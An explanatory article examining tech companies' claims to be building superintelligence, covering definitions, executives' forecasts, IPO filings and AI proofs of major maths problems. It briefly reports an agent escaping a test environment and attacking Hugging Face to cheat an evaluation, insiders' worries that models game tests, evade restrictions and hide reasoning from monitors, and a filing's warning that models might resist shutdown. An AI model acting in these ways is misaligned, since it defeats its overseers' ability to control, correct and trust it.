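# Company claims to be building superintelligence, and whether current AI products support them

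## What do the two sides mean by superintelligence and by current products?

In 2026 AI systems proved famous theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but chatbots also told people who wanted to wash their car to walk to the car wash, which would have left the car behind.

Several of the largest technology companies say they are building superintelligence, roughly AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. Believers tend to cite results like the theorems, and doubters tend to cite answers like the one about the car wash. Part of this disagreement is about what the words mean. "Superintelligence" has gained looser meanings since 2025, and "AI" can refer to a free chatbot on a phone or to thousands of copies of a company's best model working on one problem.

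### The original definition

The idea goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. He guessed that the first one would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, but the two sides disagree about whether they lead to anything ultraintelligent.

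The philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to make "superintelligence" the standard term. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect far more capable than the most gifted people "in practically every field". Those fields include social skills and general wisdom as well as creativity in science. By that definition, a system that could prove any provable theorem but lacked general wisdom would not qualify. Bostrom left open what a superintelligence consists of, so it could be one computer or a network of them. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but they are not intellects, and one human brain outperforms them at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the definition that most people now use, an intellect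 that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted in the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*.

The definition does not quantify "greatly" or "virtually". In a lecture critical of Bostrom, Wilks (2019) pointed out that Bostrom concedes that a similar formula is vague. Wilks also explained that the definition has to mention many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess.

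Chess shows that a machine can be superhuman in one field without being superintelligent. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, dates the dominance of chess computers from 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts the rating of the program Stockfish at about 3700, against a human record of 2882. In theory, that gap gives Stockfish odds of about 100 to 1 against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. But even within chess, the essay says, Stockfish doesn't understand every position better than every person does.

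In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky (2016) grades performance within a domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman (better than all people most of the time), strongly superhuman (better than all people by a significant margin) or optimal (as good as possible). A superintelligence has to reach one of the top two grades in all cognitive domains. He includes "optimal" because in some games, such as noughts and crosses, no player, however intelligent, can force a win against a careful opponent. His "all" is stricter than Bostrom's "virtually all", so falling short in a single domain would rule out superintelligence under his definition but not necessarily under Bostrom's.

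Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, which is a lower standard than superintelligence. Companies define it differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A company could reach AGI by its own definition and still be well short of superintelligence, because matching people in general is much less than exceeding the best of them by a wide margin.

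Good also argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that people would then need to invent nothing further, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The process is now called recursive self-improvement. In Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book, it starts with a "seed AI" that makes a smarter version of itself, which then does the same. Recursive self-improvement is a possible route to superintelligence but not part of its definition. AI could speed up its own development for years and still be worse than people at many things.

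### Looser uses of the word

Meta uses "superintelligence" to mean two very different things. One is "personal superintelligence", an assistant that helps each user with that user's own aims. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'* reports that the company has used the term since June 2025 and has renamed its AI team Meta Superintelligence Labs. The other is the older sense of the word, which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used when he recently wrote that he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

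On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy papers. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the new term currently has the same legal meaning as the old one. The statute, which Giella quotes, covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans define, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A spam filter would probably meet this definition. Superintelligence in this sense has existed for decades, and a company's claim to have built it doesn't indicate how capable the system is.

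Trump's stated reason for the order is that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that he said this in a speech to the United Nations a week earlier. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes the order as part of an attempt to repair the technology's poor standing with the public.

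The order has little legal effect so far. Arnold & Porter note that it changes no statute, puts no duty on private companies and sets no penalty. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new federal definition that reflects the abilities of the latest systems, but only Congress could enact one. Meanwhile, usage is mixed. Giella found both terms on the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu of California expects Congress to reserve "SI" for a language model that has reached superintelligence or come close to it, which would restore something like Bostrom's meaning.

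Companies are also split over the word. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*, an opinion piece against the change, reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX adopted the term on their earnings calls for the third quarter of 2026, while Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept to "AI". Some academics object to the term as well. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who called it "just marketing", and reports that Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, said it exaggerates what AI can do at present. These objections are to the name, and would stand even if superintelligence in Bostrom's sense were a year away.

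### How a company makes a model and turns it into a product

Most of the AI products in this dispute run on large language models. A large language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and predicts what comes next. Companies build one in roughly three stages.

The first stage is text prediction. Engineers gather an enormous body of text, including web pages, books and computer code, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when p is 1/2 and about 4.6 when p is 1/100. The software shifts each weight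 slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns a great deal of grammar and many facts without anyone entering them by hand, because they improve its predictions. But the training steers it towards likely continuations, which can be false.

After this stage, the network does little except continue text. If someone types a question, it may produce five more questions, as an exam paper would. To turn it into an assistant, the company puts it through a second stage, instruction training, using examples of requests with good replies. Human raters or other models also compare pairs of replies, and the company adjusts the network's weights to favour the kind of reply rated higher.

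Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks comes last. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that must pass certain tests. Software marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way write out long working before they answer, and often check it and start again when it goes wrong. The method suits mathematics and programming especially well, but it is harder to apply where no program can mark the answer, as with most everyday advice.

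Users interact with a product rather than the model alone. The product combines the model with settings, tools such as web search, a price tier, limits on computing time, and standing instructions that the company writes and users usually do not see. Any of these can change an answer. A company may give a paying customer's question several minutes of computing and a free user's question a few seconds, or it may send questions that look easy to a smaller, cheaper model. Two people who type the same words into the same app can therefore be using different systems.

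A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. In a simple harness, the model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result as text, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. An agent is a model that uses a harness to carry out a task over many steps. Larger harnesses run many agents at once and throw away work that fails a check.

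A sceptical columnist at ITWeb asks whether the intelligence people praise lies in the model alone or in the whole system behind its performance, including the data centres and the staff who correct errors. The answer may matter less than it seems for the definition of superintelligence, because Bostrom's wording already allows a network of computers. A model plus its harness could therefore count, provided that the combination works as a single intellect. Human experts who quietly fix its mistakes can't be counted in the same way, because their skill is part of what the machine must exceed.

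Testers compare models and agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Two terms for faults come up often in the debate. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a claim about a court case that never took place. Jaggedness is very uneven ability, where a model does well on hard tasks but fails at tasks that look easy to people.

The theorems and the car wash are an example of jaggedness only if the same system produces both under similar conditions. The two sides often have different systems in mind. Companies and their defenders usually mean the companies' strongest model, run in an elaborate harness with a large computing budget. Critics usually mean the chat product they and their friends use, often the free version.

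### Pursuing superintelligence, nearing it and having it

A company that says it is pursuing superintelligence is making a claim about its own aims. The relevant evidence is its budgets, hiring, research plans and orders for computing equipment. A chatbot's mistakes are little evidence against that claim, since people can pursue a goal long before they reach it, as inventors did when they spent decades pursuing powered flight with machines that crashed.

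The claim that superintelligence is near is a forecast. It is based on how fast AI's abilities have risen, whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, and a judgement that the current approach (larger language models, more reinforcement learning, better tools) will not stall before it gets there. Product failures can count against this forecast, but some count far more than others. A mistake is weak evidence of a limit if it disappears with the next model or when the same model gets more time to reason. Forecasters with short timelines do have to explain mistakes that persist through several generations of models and that the best systems still make at their highest reasoning settings.

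The claim that superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, has arrived is by far the hardest to support. Proving a great theorem can show superhuman skill in a branch of mathematics, as Deep Blue's victory did in chess, but it doesn't show superhuman skill in other fields. Refuting the claim takes less evidence. On Yudkowsky's wording, one cognitive domain in which the system is clearly worse than people would be enough. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows some exceptions, but he does not say how many.

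A single silly answer does not meet either standard, since a system can be superhuman in a field and still make errors there, as Stockfish does in chess. The critic needs to identify a whole kind of intellectual work at which the strongest system, with its full tools and computing time, reliably does worse than capable people. A screenshot from a free chatbot may be a reason to look for such a weakness.

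## Which companies say they are building superintelligence, and what have they claimed?

OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and the start-up Safe Superintelligence have all said they intend to build superintelligence. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are pursuing something close to it under other names. Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, has been forecasting superintelligence for years. Most of these statements are aims or forecasts. A few executives also say that "the singularity" has already arrived, but the meaning of that term is even less settled than that of superintelligence.

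### OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made many of the company's boldest statements on his personal blog. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days (!)", as Morris reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (2024). Two to three thousand days from then falls between March 2030 and December 2032.

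In *Reflections*, a post from January 2025, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim beyond that, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He did not say what the true sense is. The traditional understanding of AGI is presumably the definition in OpenAI's charter, which Time quoted in its report on the post. Two weeks later, when rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly reached AGI, Altman told his followers to calm down, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*. The Washington Times (2025) observed that Altman publishes his major predictions on his own blog rather than on OpenAI's website, and later appears to tone them down.

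His next long post, *Three Observations* (February 2025), gives the reasoning behind the forecasts. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On that rule, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so steady progress needs exponentially growing spending. He argued that the spending is still worthwhile because the economic and social value of each added step rises faster than exponentially, and he saw no reason for the growth in investment to stop. He gave no figures for the claim about value, though most of his argument depends on it. The same post predicted that software agents would be great at some things "but surprisingly bad at others", so Altman was telling readers to expect jaggedness well before the car wash question became a joke.

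In June 2025 Altman went further, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* that "humanity is close to building digital superintelligence" and describing OpenAI as a superintelligence research company "before anything else". He also wrote that ChatGPT in a sense already has more power than any person in history. Although this sounds like a claim that superintelligence has arrived, he supports it with the number of people who rely on ChatGPT, which measures influence and could support the same claim about a popular search engine.

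In a podcast published in late July 2026, Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, compares this with the meaning that futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized in 2005. Kurzweil's singularity is an unmistakable break, after which machine intelligence overtakes humanity and technological progress becomes impossible to predict. He expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of people and computers around 2045. Altman's version begins gradually, while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. It is hard to think of an observation that would count against this version because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, each new ability could pass for another sign that the transformation has begun.

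OpenAI makes more modest claims about its existing models. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said people could eventually see the model as the start of AGI, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Altman told Axios the same week that models were becoming "superhuman" in some capabilities. AI results in mathematics that year already supported this narrower claim.

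### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff in a memo of 30 June 2025 that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight". In the memo, which Fortune (2025) obtained, he put the company's AI businesses under Meta Superintelligence Labs and made Alexandr Wang their chief. Wang had run Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Meta had just invested in Scale AI, and the size of that investment, $14.8 billion according to PPC Land, is stronger evidence of Meta's aim than any memo.

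A month later, Zuckerberg wrote in a public letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence was "now in sight". His one piece of evidence was that Meta had seen glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves over the past few months. He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable" but gave no measurement of it. The letter also does not define superintelligence. Fortune (2025), reporting on the accompanying video, called the term vague and supplied a definition.

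The letter describes Meta's planned personal assistant, which would know its user deeply and see and hear through devices such as glasses. Such an assistant could be very useful without being better than the best humans at anything. Zuckerberg contrasted his plan with that of unnamed rivals who, he said, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work.

The lab's releases have been ordinary for a lab named after superintelligence. In September 2025 Wang announced Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and in April 2026 the lab released its first new language model, Muse Spark. By September 2026 the blogger Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judged that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated progress at the frontier and that other companies would find it hard to catch up.

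### Safe Superintelligence, Microsoft and Alibaba

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. In their founding statement, they said the company had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", but gave no date. They planned to sell nothing in the meantime, so there would be no chatbot whose mistakes people could point to. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever estimated that AI that learns as well as a human and then becomes superhuman was about five to twenty years away. He doubted that making today's systems larger would be enough.

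In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's consumer AI division, announced the company's version, "humanist superintelligence". He meant very advanced AI that serves people and works within limits, often on one kind of problem. His main example was medicine, and he told Reuters that he could see a way to "medical superintelligence" within two to three years. A system that diagnosed patients better than any doctor would be a great achievement, but it would not meet Bostrom's definition because, much like Stockfish, it would be superhuman only in its field. Suleyman gave a field and a date, so people will be able to check his forecast by the end of 2028.

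At Alibaba's annual cloud conference in September 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu treated AGI as certain to come and called it only a starting point. He said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence that improves itself and surpasses humans, which is close to the older sense of "superintelligence". He set out three stages towards it: AI that learns from people, AI that acts on their behalf, and AI that improves itself. He gave no year for the last stage.

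### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mostly avoids the word "superintelligence". He writes instead of "powerful AI", meaning AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, or of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Quartz counted the second phrase 12 times in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Millions of copies of a "powerful AI" system working together at machine speed would come close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

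Amodei makes bolder claims than most about recursive self-improvement. In the January essay, he estimated that AI might be "only 1–2 years away" from autonomously building its next generation (quoted in Lockwood's public notes on AI). In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors, and that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI was surpassing humans "in domain after domain". He does not say in either essay that the process runs without people. In June 2025, Altman had already described AI tools that help researchers build better AI as a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, so executives use the same term for a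 helpful coding assistant and for a machine that designs its own replacement. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI development, at Anthropic and elsewhere, are better evidence than executives' use of the term.

Demis Hassabis, who was then running Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that humanity was standing at the "foothills of the singularity", as quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. The phrase implies that the singularity is near but doesn't say how near. His earlier forecast was more cautious and more specific. According to Lockwood, who also keeps a list of executives' predictions, Hassabis expected AGI to "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035. Not everyone who sells AI is so optimistic. On the same list, the chief executive of the Chinese company Baidu put AGI more than ten years away.

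Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in July 2026, in reply to a post on X about recent advances, but he did not say what would count as a singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the advances included an incident earlier that month, in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, objected that the agent was still pursuing a task that people had set, and that OpenAI was able to shut it down. In his view, a singularity would also require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself.

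### What the companies tell investors

A company that sells shares to the American public has to file a prospectus, and investors can sue over false statements in it. Claims in a prospectus should therefore be more carefully worded than claims in a blog post, where a company can exaggerate with few consequences.

In January 2026 Musk called AI data centres in space "a no-brainer" and said that within two to three years they would be the cheapest place to run AI. SpaceX told investors in its draft prospectus that the plan involved unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability" (CNA's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*). The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the regulator on 20 May. The filing shows that the AI division lost $2.47 billion on revenue of $818 million in the first quarter, and accounted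 for three-quarters of the company's capital spending, according to The Korea Herald's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control*. It also puts the company's potential market at $28.5 trillion, much of which depends on technology that nobody has built.

Anthropic filed for an IPO in late October 2026. It warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist shutdown, and that AI-assisted research could move faster than the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. The risk section takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies are legally required to list what might go wrong, and investors can't later accuse them of hiding a danger they have listed,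 so these warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic believes superintelligence is on the way. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. The warnings are also worded conditionally throughout, as things AI could do.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, concludes that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Mowshowitz also finds that the company plays down the danger and tries to sound as much like a normal business as possible. CBS News notes that AI cannot yet improve itself in the full sense. The filing is therefore evidence of an aim backed by very large sums, but it does not report that Anthropic has built superintelligence.

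The table sorts the main statements by the three kinds of claim: pursuing superintelligence, nearing it and having it.

| Company | Statement | Kind | Term defined? | Could it be proved wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | "One goal and one product" (June 2024) | Aim | No | Yes, if it turns to other products |
| OpenAI | Aiming at superintelligence "in the true sense" (January 2025) | Aim | No | Only by its spending and plans |
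| OpenAI | "Close to building" it (June 2025) | Nearness | No | Not without a date |
| OpenAI | "In the singularity" (July 2026) | Arrival | Loosely, as a gradual change | Hardly |
| Meta | "Now in sight" (July 2025) | Nearness | No | Not without a date |
| Alibaba | Superintelligence as the ultimate goal (September 2025) | Aim | Partly: it improves itself and surpasses humans | Only by its spending and plans |
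| Microsoft | Medical superintelligence in two to three years (November 2025) | Nearness | Yes, for one field | Yes, by the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | AI may build its successor by itself in one to two years (January 2026) | Nearness | Yes | Partly, by January 2028; "may" leaves room |
| Google DeepMind | "Foothills of the singularity" (May 2026) | Nearness | No | No |
| SpaceX (xAI) | "We are in the Singularity" (July 2026) | Arrival | No | No |

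None of these companies says it has superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The two claims that something has already arrived are about the singularity, and they are among the hardest to test. The forecasts that someone could check are about narrower subjects, such as medicine or the automation of AI research.

### Predictions that have fallen due

Altman's best prediction is from *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". That prediction came true. An unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics for well over a century, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, by Mowshowitz, had called the set of predictions around this one bold, while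 remarking on how much room for interpretation their wording left. Altman didn't need that room here, because the results went far beyond the minor insight that would have been enough to make him right.

His prediction for 2025 is harder to judge. In January of that year he wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change the output of companies. In June he wrote that 2025 had seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work. That is true of programming, but it is an easier test than the January one, because an agent can do real work without noticeably raising its employer's output. The January prediction also could not strictly be wrong, because it said only that agents "may" do this. His third prediction is that 2027 "may" bring robots that do tasks in the real world.

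In April 2024 Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. That forecast was wrong, as he implicitly acknowledged at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 by moving the date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. The end of 2026 is now weeks away, and people can still argue about whether AI is "smarter than any human", because the phrase is vague and AI already beats nearly everyone at mathematics. If the phrase means intelligence in general, Bostrom thought AI had not reached that point by the summer of 2026. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but compared working with current AI to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", because the systems do not keep learning (The Week).

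Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, which Lockwood lists as a forecast of superintelligence. Amodei has not said that it has come, and his November essay describes AI that is still passing humans in one domain after another. If powerful AI hasn't come by the end of 2026, that will rule out only the most optimistic part of his forecast, because he gave 2026 as the earliest date.

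The prediction that came true was about what AI would be able to do in one kind of work, and the one that clearly failed was about AI overtaking people in general. With so few cases, this difference may be chance, but it gives some reason to trust executives more about particular abilities, which they can see in their own laboratories before anyone else, than about the arrival of something they haven't defined.

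### Are the claims just marketing?

These companies need enormous amounts of money, and the prospect of superintelligence gives investors a good reason to provide it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how, in early September 2026, both companies were preparing potentially record-breaking share sales while assuring governments that their models were safe. Altman's rule about logarithms is also an argument for exponentially growing investment. If investors came to believe that AI would level off as a good writing and coding tool, a company like SpaceX, whose AI division loses three dollars for every dollar it takes in, would be worth much less. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that many of Altman's statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts to think about the future.

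A subtler version of the argument covers the warnings too, since a company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful. An essay in Prospect in October 2026 argued that the industry's boosters and its prophets of doom are more alike than they seem, because both proclaim the technology's "awesome power". The essay quotes the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, who complained that the news treats people inside the industry as the experts and puts its critics in a "sceptics box". On this view, talk of extinction also distracts from existing harms, such as lost jobs, stolen creative work and the companies' power.

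OpenAI's handling of Astra shows why outsiders find companies' claims about their AI hard to judge. In August 2026, the company told Axios first that it was slowing the model's release because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" risk level in OpenAI's safety framework (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). A responsible company would do that, but so might one that wanted the world to know how powerful its next model was.

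The marketing theory is less convincing when insiders make statements that harm themselves or their company. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic around the start of September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who also worked at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Coxon gave up his job, and both men gave arguments to anyone who wanted to regulate or sue Anthropic just before it sold shares. Axios' *AI+* (2026) described insiders at several companies quitting or going public with grave concerns as early as February.

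Amodei's call for a slowdown is a more doubtful case. He wrote in September, weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus, that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Chief executives seldom tell future shareholders that their product is improving too fast. Altman agreed with him and said pacing had been a main topic of recent discussions at OpenAI (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Musk replied "Dario is right" (Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

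But the proposal committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Everything else depended on its rivals and on governments, and President Trump refused. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus confirms that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Amodei also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a company in the lead has less to fear from such a slowdown than one trying to catch up. Romero reports that some readers dismissed the essay as a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale, although he chose to take it at face value.

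Part 2, in November, counts somewhat more in Amodei's favour because in it he proposed legislation that would require audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If Mowshowitz is right about the business plan, Amodei was asking Congress to restrict what his company is counting on. Proposing a law is still easier than making a sacrifice, but the law would apply to Anthropic too.

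On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many current employees at Anthropic and OpenAI question whether their companies' strongest unreleased models are too powerful to release. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two of their worries. The first is that reinforcement learning can teach a model to game its tests and get round its restrictions. The second is that the most advanced internal systems increasingly hide their reasoning, or give explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that these models are reportedly far more capable than the ones the public can use, so public chatbots may be a poor guide to what the companies have built.

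Members of Congress called for oversight after the report, and in premarket trading on the morning it appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. The report may not have caused the fall. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

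The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't test the models they describe. Their evidence is still better than a chief executive's blog post, because they work with the systems and were not speaking for the company. But they describe AI that its makers struggle to control, and a system can be deceptive and dangerous while remaining worse than people at much intellectual work. Even if every detail is right, the report doesn't show that either company has superintelligence.

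### Dissent, and what sincerity can show

Not everyone with a financial stake in AI talks this way. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips to most of these companies and would profit from excitement about AI. Yet The Week reports that he dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up". He has since adopted the Trump administration's phrase "super intelligence", but he uses it for AI of every kind, so it doesn't commit him to any claim about how capable AI is or will be. Like Altman, Huang has a commercial interest in what he says, because fear of AI could bring restrictions on data centres and chips.

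The scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, wrote of the chief executives who announced the singularity that "none of them has actually defined what they mean". He considered some possible meanings and found that none had come true. There is no age of abundance, people can still switch the systems off, and some employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly hired people again. As the table shows, his complaint about definitions is correct for Musk and nearly correct for Altman. It is less fair to Amodei, who defines powerful AI and has not announced a singularity. Marcus also forecast that if a singularity comes, it will not be in this decade, a claim that deserves the same scrutiny as the executives' forecasts.

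A speaker's motive is reason to discount a claim considerably when it rests only on the speaker's word. This applies to Zuckerberg's claim that superintelligence is "in sight" and Altman's claim to be "close to building" it, because both gave outsiders almost nothing to check. Motive matters much less once there is a proof to read or a model to test, since a mathematician can check a proof without knowing whether its owner was about to sell shares.

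There is fairly strong evidence that many insiders mean what they say. Even the Prospect essay, one of the harshest attacks on them, grants that industry leaders now seem to believe their own myth. But sincere beliefs can be wrong. The same essay recalls that some of the researchers who founded the field in the 1950s expected machines to think like humans within a couple of decades. Those researchers had little financial stake in the prediction, and it was wrong. Altman's prediction about novel insights was right, although Ars Technica mocked the post containing it as reading like a teenager's first science fiction novel.

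## What can the strongest systems do?

The best evidence for the companies' claims comes from mathematics, where AI systems have proved statements that people had failed to prove for generations. The most famous results came from unreleased models running with far more computing time than an ordinary customer gets. Public models have also improved quickly on tests that earlier models did poorly on. Outside mathematics and programming, the results are more mixed.

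### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move and are standard tools in aircraft design and weather forecasting. For about 90 years mathematicians wondered whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

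On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that blowup can happen. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a solution in which a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest. A vortex forms that spirals inward, stretches like spaghetti and speeds up as it shrinks, while the total energy stays finite. The hard part was making enormous terms in the equations cancel so exactly that the force stays smooth even as the speed becomes infinite. Real water can't do this because it consists of molecules, whereas the equations treat it as continuous.

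About 10,000 agents working at once found the proof in 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), they ran on a model that was not available to the public and that OpenAI considers significantly more capable than its public model, GPT-6 Astra. Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step.

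OpenAI's executives put the computing cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) estimates that the roughly 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes accounted for 130 billion of those tokens, or about $6.5 million.

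OpenAI's staff steered the agents but did not supply the mathematics. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that flows can blow up. Nearly 100 agents then solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach, so they moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. In Metz (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems*, the team compares its role to a bumblebee carrying pollen. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University disputes the credit because OpenAI started after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen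 any of that work.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers where the sum has no finite value. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. If the hypothesis is true, then for all but small values of x, the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is off by less than (√x ln x)/(8π). There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate would be off by less than about 1.1 million.

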